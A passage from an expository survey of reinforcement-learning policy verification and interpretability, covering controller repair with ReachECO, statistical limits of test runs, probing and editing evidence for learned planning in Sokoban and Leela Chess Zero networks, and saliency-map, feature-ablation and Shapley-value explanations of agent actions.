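The guarantee assumes that the shield predicts the effect of each action correctly, that its sensors are accurate, and that the car starts outside the losing set. For complicated systems, the losing set is hard to compute. According to Marzari and colleagues, researchers have demonstrated shields mainly on small problems with a finite number of states. A shield can also hide a bad policy. If it overrides the network constantly, the car may be safe but drive poorly, because the designers trained only the network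 to drive well.

### Repairing a controller that fails

Designers can retrain a controller that fails verification, but retraining changes the policy everywhere and may introduce new failures. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a method that uses the failed proof to select which actions to change.

ReachECO works on controllers that divide the state space into a grid and take the same action throughout each cell. The experiments used Differentiable Weightless Controllers, which are trained much like neural networks but end up as circuits of small lookup tables. A verifier can read off the action in each cell instead of computing bounds on a network's output.

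The method runs reachability analysis forward until it finds a set of states that could lead to a violation. It then searches for a different action that avoids the violation, going back a step each time there is none. In the braking car's run, no action at d = 0.5 avoids the violation, but braking at d = 1 does, so the repair would be to brake in the cell that contains d = 1 and v = 1. If two repairs need different actions in the same cell, a solver looks for a choice that satisfies every repair, and the method goes back further if there isn't one. After each repair, the method rechecks the affected steps.

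Kresse and colleagues proved that the method always finishes, and that any controller it returns as repaired is safe in the model. The method can also return "unknown". If it tries every available action, it will find an assignment of actions to cells that passes the verifier's approximate analysis, provided one exists.

The tests covered three tasks. In adaptive cruise control, a car must not hit the car in front. In Docking2D, a spacecraft must approach a docking point without exceeding a speed limit that tightens as it gets closer. In Car2D, a car must steer around two obstacles. All nine controllers passed verification in the end.

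| Task | Controllers | Unsafe runs in tests before repair | Extent of repair | Time for repair and verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 5 | 12% to 33% | 8.2% of states on average | about 2 seconds |
| Docking2D | 3 | none, none and 24% | 5, 0 and 3,309 cells | 15 to 65 minutes |
| Car2D | 1 | none in 1,000 | 39 cells | 42 seconds |

On cruise control, the repairs also raised the average reward from 2,434 to 3,861, because collisions carry a large penalty. Retraining the same controllers on the failures the verifier found also made them safe, but it changed the action in 96.9% of states and took about 25 seconds.

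The two-second figure depends on giving ReachECO the exact losing set, which is known for this simple task. Without it, the repair took 19 seconds, and full braking was the only alternative action the method could consider, because searching over 11 actions was too slow.

The cruise-control model also makes the task easier than real driving by assuming that the car in front keeps a constant speed and that the controlled car can brake at 100 metres per second squared, about ten times the acceleration of gravity. When the gap is closing at 20 metres per second, such a car needs 2 metres to match the speed of the car in front. At a more realistic 8 metres per second squared, it would need 25 metres, so the proof doesn't apply to an ordinary car.

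In Car2D, 1,000 test runs found no failures, but the verifier reported a possible collision after three steps. Test runs almost never visited some of the cells that ReachECO changed. Kresse and colleagues say that the verifier may have found a rare failure that the tests missed, or that its over-estimates may have produced a false alarm. The repaired controller can be verified in either case, but the repair doesn't show whether the original was dangerous.

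The largest of these systems has four state variables, and Kresse and colleagues call higher-dimensional systems the main challenge ahead. The method as tested also doesn't apply to an ordinary ReLU network, whose action can vary continuously with the state.

### Policies with memory

For a policy with memory, a verifier can raise false alarms about hidden states (the information stored from earlier steps) that no real history could produce. For example, the car with only a distance sensor estimates its speed as twice the drop between two successive readings. An engineer wants to prove that it never brakes for an obstacle more than 5 away. A verifier that allows any pair of readings finds a violation when the previous reading is 10 and the current one is 5.5, because the estimated speed is then 9 and the car brakes. But if the car's top speed is 3, the distance can't drop by more than 1.5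 between readings, and the property holds for every pair that can really occur.

Here one inequality rules out the impossible pairs. A recurrent network may store hundreds of numbers whose relationships nobody designed, so no such inequality is available. The set of possible hidden states also depends on the policy, because the policy's actions affect what it observes next, so engineers have to work out the set again if they retrain the network.

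Marzari and colleagues describe two existing approaches. The first replaces the network's memory with a finite number of states, as in the finite-state machines that researchers extract from recurrent policies, and checks the result against a model of the environment. The proof covers the network only if the finite version includes everything the network can do. The second runs reachability analysis on the hidden state and the environment together, as in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026), and requires known equations of motion. With either approach, the number of cases can grow exponentially with the size of the memory or the length of the run. Even if a verifier could tell instantly which hidden states are possible, finding all the unsafe ones would still be intractable in general.

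### What test runs can establish

Test runs don't require anyone to analyse the network or its memory. If a policy fails in a proportion p of runs, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a policy fails in 0.1% of runs, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 independent runs is just under 5%. So if an engineer sees no failures in 3,000 runs, the failure rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. After n runs without a failure, the limit at that confidence is about 3/n, so the failure rate in Car2D, which had 1,000 such runs, is below about 0.3%. To get below one in a million, an engineer would need about three million runs without a failure.

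A rate below 0.1% still allows up to 1,000 failures in a million runs. The limit also applies only to the conditions the engineer sampled, including the length of the run. Suppose the engineer tests the braking network 3,000 times from d = 4, with random speeds between 2 and 3, and ends each run after one second. All 3,000 runs pass because every car is still at least 1.5 from the obstacle, but they would all have crashed if the runs had continued.

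Test runs aren't independent evidence if they share a hidden cause, such as a simulator that always has dry roads. If an engineer retrains the policy after the tests, the old runs don't count towards the new policy's failure rate.

Unlike the proofs in this section, tests on a real road don't need a model of the road. They can also show whether a proof's model is accurate. For example, the barrier proof for the braking car assumes that each step of braking reduces the speed by 1, and an engineer can check this on a wet road before relying on the proof.

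## Do networks trained without a planner learn to plan?

Planning means choosing an action by representing future actions and evaluating their outcomes. The braking network does not plan, because it computes its score from the current speed and distance alone and represents no later action or outcome. Researchers call such a shortcut a heuristic. It can look like foresight because the network brakes from further away at higher speeds.

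Some systems plan because engineers built a planner into them. MuZero, for example, learns a model of its environment and runs a search on that model before each move. Model-free reinforcement learning supplies neither a model nor a search. It only adjusts the network's weights so that actions that led to reward become more likely. If a network trained this way plans, it has learned to do so within its own weights.

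### What would count as evidence

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They define a plan as a sequence of possible future actions.

Good play could come from many good heuristics rather than planning, so researchers look inside the network for information about its future actions. They then change that information to see whether the network's behaviour changes to match, and try to find the mechanism that builds and revises the plan.

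If a network holds information about the future, that alone is weak evidence that it plans. A box at the entrance to a corridor will probably go down it, so a network that represents only the corridor holds some information about where the box will go. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) makes a similar point about language models. A model may not be planning even if researchers can decode a word it will write later. To count as planning, the representation of that word must also cause the model to write the words that lead up to it.

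### The Sokoban network

The most detailed evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. The levels that researchers used for training have four boxes and an open area of at most 8 by 8 squares. The player receives a reward of 10 for finishing a level and 1 for each box placed on a target, and loses 0.1 for every step.

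Guez and colleagues designed the network, a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), in 2019. It is a recurrent network whose memory has the same layout as the board. In the version that most later studies use, each of three layers stores 32 numbers for every square, and the network runs through all three layers three times before each move. They found that it rivalled systems with built-in planners and solved more levels when it had to wait before its first move. They took these results as a sign of planning, but had not examined the network's internal computations.

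Bush and colleagues used linear probes, which compute weighted sums of a network's activations and pick the label with the highest sum. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Both probes also had a "never" label. Each probe received only the 32 activations for that square in one layer, so it had just 160 weights and could compute little itself. These probes were far more accurate than probes that received the board itself, so the network must have computed most of the information.

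The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows over the whole board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, the predicted route first ran into an obstacle and then changed to a longer one that worked.

Bush and colleagues edited these routes to test whether the network uses them. The weights that a probe uses for "left" form a list of 32 numbers. Adding that list to the network's memory at a square makes the probe more likely to answer "left" there. The team designed levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They then added the list for "never" along the short route and the list for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the network completed the level by the long route.

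Edits to the player's route succeeded in 90.1% to 98.8% of levels, depending on the layer, and edits to a box's route in 56.2% to 80.6%. Edits using random lists of numbers of a similar size succeeded in 27.8% to 33.7% of levels for the player's route and 4.1% to 31.5% for a box's route. Some of the effect may therefore come from disrupting the short route, but most of it depends on what the edit represents.

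The plans also improved with extra computation. When Bush and colleagues made the network wait for five steps, giving it 15 more passes through its layers, the decoded routes steadily came closer to its later actions. Early in training, the network began to benefit from waiting around when the probes began to work well. One would expect this if the network uses the extra time to plan, although two abilities can appear together without one causing the other.

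In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC network and tested it on harder levels. Their probe predicted box directions up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Letting the network wait six steps raised its success rate by 4.7%. The network also sometimes walked in circles before making a move it couldn't undo, and its decoded plan changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times.

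The results include clear examples of information that a probe can decode but the network may hardly use. The table gives each probe's accuracy as an F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms and is 100 for a perfect probe. The last column shows how often an edit based on the probe changed the network's action as intended.

| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Average success of edits |
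|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction of the player | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The probe for the next box is slightly more accurate than the one for the player's direction, yet editing the representation it detects has almost no effect. The network may still use this information, because the edit may fail by conflicting with what the network stores about other squares. But anyone relying on the F1 scores alone would have overestimated how much of this information guides the network's actions.

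### How the network builds a route

These probes showed that the network stores routes, but not how it produces them. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the mechanism in the network from the 2024 study by examining the network's channels. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. A channel is one of those numbers taken across all the squares, so it can be drawn as a map. The three layers have 96 channels in total.

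They classed 59 of these as path channels. A high value in a "box right" channel at some square means the network plans to push a box right from there. Of the 59, 20 represent box movements, 10 represent player movements, and 29 combine several directions. The other 37 channels mostly hold the next action or the positions of objects, or have no clear meaning.

Short-term path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and long-term channels cover steps about 10 to 50 ahead. The network needs both kinds when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel stores the second push until the first is over, then transfers it to a short-term channel.

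The network builds and revises routes in five ways, which overlap in time:

1. **Starting.** When a box, the player or a target appears in the observation, the network activates path channels on or next to its square.
2. **Extending.** Kernels lengthen these fragments. A kernel is a small grid of weights that the network applies at every square, so that each square's new value depends on its neighbours. Some kernels extend a route forwards from a box and others extend it backwards from a target. The kernels for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a route tends to turn only when it can't continue.
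3. **Stopping.** Walls, targets and other boundaries add negative values, which keep a route from running past them.
4. **Pruning.** The same kernels also spread negative values. If a route hits a wall, the negative value there travels back along the route and erases its last few squares, and another route can then grow.
5. **Competing.** At each square, the short-term channels for different directions suppress one another, so the strongest direction wins. Long-term channels don't take part, which lets the network keep plans for later.

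Suppose a box is on the first square of an empty row and its target is on the fourth. The network activates "box right" at the first square because of the box, and at the third because of the target. A forward kernel extends the route from the first square to the second, and a backward kernel extends it from the third to the second. The fragments now form a complete route of three pushes. Other channels compute where the player must stand to make each push, and the network extracts the player's next action from those channels.

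The kernels contain part of a world model that the network learned in training. They encode how each push changes a box's position, and the negative values encode that a box can't move into a wall.

### Testing the mechanism

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the path channels by ablation, removing a component's contribution to see what fails. At each step they set the stored values of some channels to zero, so those channels could still receive new values from the observation and from other channels but could not carry their own contents forward. Ablating the 59 path channels this way cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while ablating the 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%. Ablating 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

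They also edited the channels to make the network take a different action:

| What they edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next action, copied across the board | 99.7% |
| Next action, at the player's square | 98.9% |
| Box and player path channels | 88.1% |
| Box path channels only | 86.3% |
| Player path channels only | 53.2% |
| Box directions, using the 2024 probe | 82.5% |
| Player directions, using the 2024 probe | 20.7% |

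The two highest scores are weak evidence of planning because those channels feed almost directly into the output. The scores for path channels are better evidence, but they are generous, since an edit counted as a success if it could produce at least one of the alternative actions. The 2024 probe for box directions scored 49.3% on a stricter measure, the average over the alternatives. The player's path channels scored lower partly because they matter only when the player isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves of both kinds.

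The researchers tested pruning separately. On one level of 20 by 20 squares, the network extended a route backwards from the target to a junction and then straight on, because the kernels for going straight are stronger. The route then turned and hit a wall. Negative values spread back towards the junction, the other branch replaced this one, and the network found the solution. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route through the wall. They did the same in cases from 512 other levels where part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. Forcing that value to be positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. They think the second figure is lower because negative values in short-term channels also come from competition between directions.

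To test competition between routes, they used a level with two equally good routes to a target. Normally one route soon suppressed the other, but both stayed active after they removed the kernels connecting "down" with "right".

The same types of channel and kernel appeared in four more networks trained from different random starting weights. This makes it unlikely that the mechanism is an accident of one training run, though it doesn't exclude other explanations that pass the same tests. The account also doesn't explain how the network decides when to switch between boxes, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the chosen plan.

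Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave groups of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether such networks form plans, without showing them the published answer. The agents recovered an average of 8.33 of 11 findings from the earlier probing study by Bush and colleagues. They did better on the probing results than on the causal ones, and did not discover that the network plans from both ends. One researcher worked on both studies, and the agents' language models may have seen the original paper in training, so this is only weak independent confirmation.

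### From a 10×10 board to a 40×40 one

A good account of a mechanism should also suggest how to change what the network can do. The Sokoban network was trained only on 10-by-10 boards, including the outer walls. It could solve the level with the junction at 20 by 20 squares but not at 30 by 30 or 40 by 40. Taufeeque and colleagues traced the failure to the path channels, where the activations faded as a route got longer, so the route disappeared after about 10 to 15 squares.

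They therefore multiplied the weights that update and maintain the network's memory, including the kernels that extend routes, by a constant. With a factor of 1.2, routes stayed active over longer distances and the network solved the 40×40 version. The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but according to its appendix, 1.4 made the plan get stuck in a loop on this level. The same change let the network solve another level, a long zigzag, at sizes up to 25×25, up from 15×15.

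The original output stage accepts only 10×10 boards, so the researchers replaced it with a small probe that reads the next action from the last layer. On ordinary levels, this probe agrees with the original output only 77.9% of the time. The experiment still supports the explanation, because the researchers identified a fault in the mechanism and fixed it without retraining. But it covers only a few specially designed levels, and the activations fade again on much larger boards.

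### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, normally combines a neural network with a search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the engine's policy network without the search. This network is a transformer with 109 million weights that takes in a position and gives a probability for each legal move. It has separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what the network stores at a particular square.

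"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves but a weaker version does not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook moves to h4 for checkmate, which is the third move counting both players' moves. If Leela looks ahead, information about h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move.

The main test was activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another, as in an interchange intervention. Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece. To target something more sophisticated than simple heuristics, they picked changes that greatly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original position and replaced the activations at one square in one layer with those from the altered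 position.

In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, equivalent to a fall in its probability from 50% to 13%. For comparison, the largest effect in each puzzle among 61 other squares averaged 0.55, equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%. Those 61 squares exclude the first move's landing square and the altered square.

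One attention head in layer 12 often brings information about the third move into the choice of the first, by carrying it from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Jenner and colleagues set the attention weight for that connection to zero, one of about 1.5 million in the network. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5. A drop of 1.5 would take a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Removing all 4,095 other weights in the same head had a much smaller effect.

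Other heads have attention patterns that resemble the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In puzzles that continue past the third move, the researchers stopped the heads for the piece making that move, such as the rook heads for a rook move, from carrying information away from its landing square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles, while blocking the same information in heads for other pieces had little effect. Leela therefore seems to use these heads partly to compute what a piece could do after a future move.

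A probe predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, while the same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights. The 92% partly reflects the choice of puzzles, each of which has one best line that Leela finds. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. The effects they measured were weaker in puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move.

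*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth. The fifth move's square mattered in most types of puzzle, but by very different amounts. The seventh move's square had a small effect, and a probe could predict it only slightly better from Leela than from a random network, so the seventh move is probably near the limit of what Leela can use. The attention head in layer 12 also carried information back from these later moves, mainly when the moves followed a certain pattern of captures.

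Cruz also found that probes could predict the opponent's replies, although patching the squares of those replies had little direct effect. The network might use that information indirectly, in a way that patching one square at a time doesn't detect, or it might not use it.

### Whether this is search

Looking ahead along one line of play is simpler than search, which compares several. Jenner and colleagues did not test for search. Cruz looked for search in about 600 puzzles where Leela's output was split between two first moves, each with its own likely continuation. Patching the third move's square in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other line.

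This suggests that Leela represents future moves in both lines, but it is weaker evidence that Leela compares them. A network could score each first move separately, using some information about later moves. Since the probabilities of all the moves must add up to 1, damaging one move's score would make the other move more likely even without a comparison. The groups of puzzles were also small, with 36 to 111 in each. Cruz says the results can't settle whether Leela is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

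The evidence for search is stronger in the Sokoban network. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several full or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the plan with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not do this. They couldn't find a value for each plan in its activations, and the benefit of waiting didn't correlate with how much work a standard search program needed on the same level. The 2025 study then found that the network represents multiple routes at once, and that these routes weaken when they hit obstacles and suppress one another. Taufeeque and colleagues now argue that the path activations act somewhat like a value function, and that the network is an optimizer of the kind Hubinger and colleagues described.

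But the network evaluates routes crudely. The reward penalizes every step, yet the activations don't represent a route's length. The network usually takes the shorter route because its kernels complete that route first. To test this, the researchers gave it two partly built routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7, with two squares missing from each. The network chose the longer route, but it chose the shorter one when the longer route had three squares missing and the shorter had two.

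It is still reasonable to say this network plans. It represents future pushes, rejects routes that its partial world model rules out, and follows the one that remains. This may not count as search in the stricter sense, since the network doesn't predict each route's reward. Someone who expects it to behave like a search program that minimises steps would mispredict its choice in the two-route test.

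### Whether other networks would learn this

Sokoban and chess both reward looking ahead more than most tasks do. One careless push or move can lose the game, the player can see the whole board, and the rules never change. The DRC network also has features that make planning easier to learn, such as a memory laid out like the board and repeated passes before each action. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a network without this design, and in a DRC network that plays a small version of Pac-Man. They say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

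Training can also produce much simpler policies, such as the Atari ones that Danesh and colleagues reduced to fixed sequences of actions. One memorised sequence wouldn't work in Sokoban, where the network keeps getting new levels.

Leela's developers trained it to reproduce the results of a tree search guided by an earlier network, so it is also not a clean example of a network trained without a planner. The policy network has no search program at test time, so the network itself must compute any look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues found. Leela shows that a network can learn some look-ahead from a planner's choices. The Sokoban network is better evidence that planning can arise without a planner, because it learned only from rewards.

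The evidence that language models plan varies by model. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes information that would be useful for planning from information that changes what a model later writes. In its patching tests, information stored at a line break affected the later text of only one model, Gemma-3-27B.

Even a network that looks ahead successfully may not act on the result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports chess puzzles in which Leela's middle layers favour the winning move but its late layers override it.

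## Why did the network choose this action?

The braking network brakes at v = 3 and d = 4. We can explain this action by the input, in which the car is moving fast and the obstacle is fairly near, or by the hidden activations, which are 2 and 0 and so differ by more than 1. Both explain a single action, whereas a decision tree fitted to the network describes its whole policy. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain one action, a sequence of actions or a policy.

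### Saliency maps and their tests

A saliency map is a copy of the input image, coloured to show how much the network's output depends on each region. To make one, researchers blur or mask each small region in turn, run the network again and record how much the action scores change. Other methods use calculus to estimate the effect of a tiny change in each pixel.

In the Atari game Breakout, the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. A good tactic is to dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball reaches the bricks at the top. Saliency maps of trained networks sometimes highlight the area around the tunnel, but this is not enough to conclude that the network aims the ball at the tunnel.

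In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 11 papers that made a total of 46 claims based on saliency maps. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but the papers backed only three with further experimental evidence. Some were too vague to test, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

They then turned three explanations of their own into predictions, using a version of the Atari games that lets an experimenter move bricks or enemies before the game draws the screen. Moving a brick produces an ordinary screen, whereas blurring can produce an image that the game would never show, and the network's response to such an image may reveal little about how it plays.

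- **Tunnels in Breakout.** If the network has learned to recognise tunnels, the tunnel should stay salient when the whole wall shifts sideways. It became less salient when the wall moved left and more salient when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern.
- **The score in Amidar.** In this maze game, the displayed score is often as salient as the player's character. The network might use the score to keep track of its route, since the game has no randomness. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways, such as fixing it or resetting it every few steps. All four changed the rewards, so the network does depend on the score. But the maps hardly changed, even though some of the changes harmed play much more than others.
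- **Enemies in Amidar.** Nearby enemies seemed to be more salient, as one would expect if the network had learned to avoid them. When the researchers moved enemies closer or further away, the correlation between distance and saliency was never stronger than 0.063.

The predictions about tunnels and enemies failed. The prediction about the score was partly right, but the map could not show which changes to the score would matter. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but not for confirming them. Their experiments covered one network per game, and the Breakout test measured saliency, not where the ball went. The test therefore undermines the map as evidence that the network aims at tunnels, but does not prove that it never does.

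### Checking an explanation by editing the network

An explanation based on attribution (dividing credit for an output among the things that led to it) is more convincing if it predicts what happens when somebody changes the network. Researchers tested one this way on a network that plays CoinRun, a game in which the player runs and jumps past buzzsaws and enemies to reach a coin. A program generates each level at random, so the network can't memorise them all. The network outputs a probability for each action and an estimate of its chance of finishing the level.

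The researchers attributed this estimate to activations in a hidden layer instead of to pixels. Their method, integrated gradients, raises the activations from zero to their actual values and adds up each one's effect on the output along the way. In the braking network at v = 3 and d = 1, it would attribute +5 to the first hidden unit and −2 to the second, which add up to the score of 3. In the CoinRun network, they grouped the activations into a few features and found that these responded to recognisable objects, such as coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left.

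The features helped explain particular mistakes. At one point the estimated chance of success jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step, because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background activated the coin feature. In another run, an enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw from view. The network has no memory, so it acted as if the buzzsaw were gone, and the player hit it.

The researchers then edited the weights to remove one feature at a time. If the buzzsaw feature is what lets the network avoid buzzsaws, removing it should cause collisions with buzzsaws and little else. They tested each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused each failure:

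| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

Both edits had roughly the predicted effect. The second also increased collisions with enemies moving right, possibly because enemies can turn around. But the explanation was incomplete. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible, they caused the original network to fail on 32.2% of levels, far more than the 12.76% for the edited network. The edited network must therefore have had another way to detect buzzsaws that the attribution had missed.

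### Shapley values

Changing one part of the input at a time can miss parts that matter. Suppose a network brakes a car when at least one of two warning lights is on, and both are on. The network still brakes if only one light is switched off, so testing each light separately would suggest that neither matters.

Shapley values avoid this problem by considering every combination of inputs. They come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a group's payoff among its members. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, give the example of a parliament with two parties of 49 seats and one of 2. Any two parties can pass a law and none can do so alone, so each party has a Shapley value of 1/3.

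To explain an action, we treat the input features as the members and the probability of the action as the payoff. Let f(S) be the probability when only the features in S are known. We add the features one at a time, record how much each one changes the probability, and average over all possible orders. With two features there are two orders, so the value for speed is

φ(speed) = ½[f(speed) − f(none)] + ½[f(both) − f(distance)]

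Suppose the braking car meets only speeds of 1 and 3 and distances of 4 and 8, and all four combinations are equally common. The network brakes only at v = 3 and d = 4. To explain why it brakes there, we need four probabilities:

- Knowing neither feature, the probability of braking is 0.25.
- Knowing only that the speed is 3, it is 0.5.
- Knowing only that the distance is 4, it is 0.5.
- Knowing both, it is 1.

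Speed therefore gets ½(0.25) + ½(0.5) = 0.375, and so does distance. Together they account for the whole rise from 0.25 to 1.

Now suppose the car travels at a speed of 3 nine times out of ten, whatever the distance. The four probabilities become 0.45, 0.5, 0.9 and 1, so speed gets 0.075 and distance gets 0.475. The network, input and action haven't changed, but speed gets less credit because a speed of 3 is now normal for this car. A Shapley value therefore explains an action compared with the network's usual behaviour, and depends on what is usual.

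Shapley proved in 1953 that these values are the only ones that satisfy a short list of fairness conditions. For example, the values must add up to the total change in payoff, and a member who never changes the payoff gets nothing. These conditions don't specify how to calculate f when some features are unknown, and the values can depend heavily on the method chosen.

Suppose the obstacle is always 4 away and the speed is 1 or 3 equally often. The network also receives input from a dashboard light that comes on whenever the speed is 3, but it gives this input a weight of zero. If we infer the unknown speed from the light, knowing either one is enough to predict braking, so each gets 0.25. If we fill in unknown features independently of the known ones, speed gets 0.5 and the light gets nothing. The second result correctly shows that the network doesn't use the light. But to get it we have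 to run the network on cases that never occur, such as a speed of 1 with the light on, and a more complex network might respond to these unpredictably.

Beechey and colleagues also distinguish between the agent's action, the reward that follows, and the agent's prediction of that reward, which earlier work often confused. A feature can influence each one differently. On an empty road, a sensor reading might determine whether the car coasts or brakes gently but make almost no difference to the return.

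Exact Shapley values are slow to compute because the number of feature combinations doubles with each extra feature, reaching 65,536 with 16 features. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) introduces a faster approximate method that can also adapt as an agent's behaviour changes.

### From single actions to a whole policy

A Shapley explanation covers one state, so a person would need many of them to understand a policy. Li, Siddique and Cao introduced SILVER in 2025 to combine these explanations into a surrogate policy. The method computes a list of Shapley values for each recorded state and sorts the lists into as many clusters as there are actions. It then finds states whose lists are about equally far from the centres of two clusters, treats these states as lying on the boundary between two actions, and fits a linear formula to them.

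The method assumes that states with similar Shapley values lead to the same action. This can work when there are two actions, as in cart-pole, but with more actions a state may lie near several clusters. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2026) therefore run the network on each boundary state to see which action it would take. They tried this on two Atari games, with surrogates that included decision trees and logistic regression (a linear policy with a softmax).

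Here too, fidelity predicted return poorly. On Ms. Pac-Man, one logistic surrogate chose the same action as its network 82.9% of the time but played badly. On RoadRunner, a tree matched its network's action only 54.7% of the time but got a higher return than the network. The low fidelity may be due to the small amount of data. The method finds one boundary state per pair of actions, and Ms. Pac-Man's 9 actions form 36 pairs.

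In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) dropped the boundary states and fitted surrogates to every state the network visited in 1,000 runs. The table gives each surrogate's return as a percentage of the network's. PPO and DQN are the training methods.

| Task and training method | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
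| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
| Lunar Lander, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| Lunar Lander, DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

Linear regression did worst because it predicts the action's number and rounds it. This treats action 7 as if it lay halfway between actions 6 and 8, although the numbers are only labels. On Lunar Lander with DQN, the tree agreed with the network in 78.0% of states and the logistic surrogate in 73.0%, yet the logistic surrogate's return was more than four times the tree's.

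ReShap computes Shapley values separately from fitting these surrogates, to show which features matter, so the returns are evidence for ordinary imitation and not for Shapley values. The Shapley values are also hard to use on the Atari games, where the features are 16 numbers that a network extracts from the screen. A rule such as "feature 13 is at most 0.81" has no obvious meaning to a player. The Shapley values were more informative on Lunar Lander, whose features are quantities such as speed and angle. Vertical speed had the most influence in all the networks tested.

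Qian and colleagues also asked 50 people to work out actions from a Ms. Pac-Man tree and rate their trust in it. This tests whether people can follow the tree. Testing whether they can predict the network would be harder. The printed trees have at most three levels of tests, but the returns in the table come from the full trees.

### A policy at every layer

None of these surrogates shows how the network itself arrives at an action. Leela's chess network has 15 layers and normally produces move probabilities only after the last one. Sandmann and colleagues obtained move probabilities from every layer by switching off all later layers' contributions and passing the activations to the output stage. Researchers first used this technique, called the logit lens, on language models.

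The policies of the earlier layers can play chess, though not well. In a tournament between the layers' policies, the rating rose only from 993 at layer 5 to 1,082 at layer 10, then climbed to 2,268 at the final layer. In the middle layers, the network's ranking of the moves has almost no correlation with its final ranking, so it doesn't settle on a move early and become steadily more confident in it.

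Sometimes a middle layer of Leela ranks the winning move first but the final layer does not. Sandmann and colleagues call these positions forgotten puzzles. They collected 8,648 of them, using the same criteria they used to collect 23,601 puzzles that Leela solves. They also required Leela to find the rest of the winning line when given the first move, which makes it less likely that the middle layer was right by luck.

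The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and most solutions start with a check or a capture. Leela instead chooses a quiet move in 68.3% of cases. Nearly half of the puzzles end in checkmate, often on the player's second move.

Leela has a second output, which estimates the chance of winning from a position. Sandmann and colleagues applied it to the positions after the correct move and after Leela's preferred move. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move the better chance. Leela's policy network doesn't make this comparison when it picks a move, because the comparison requires playing each move and running the network again. Even so, the network can rate the winning position higher and still give another move a higher probability.

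### Look-ahead still works in these puzzles

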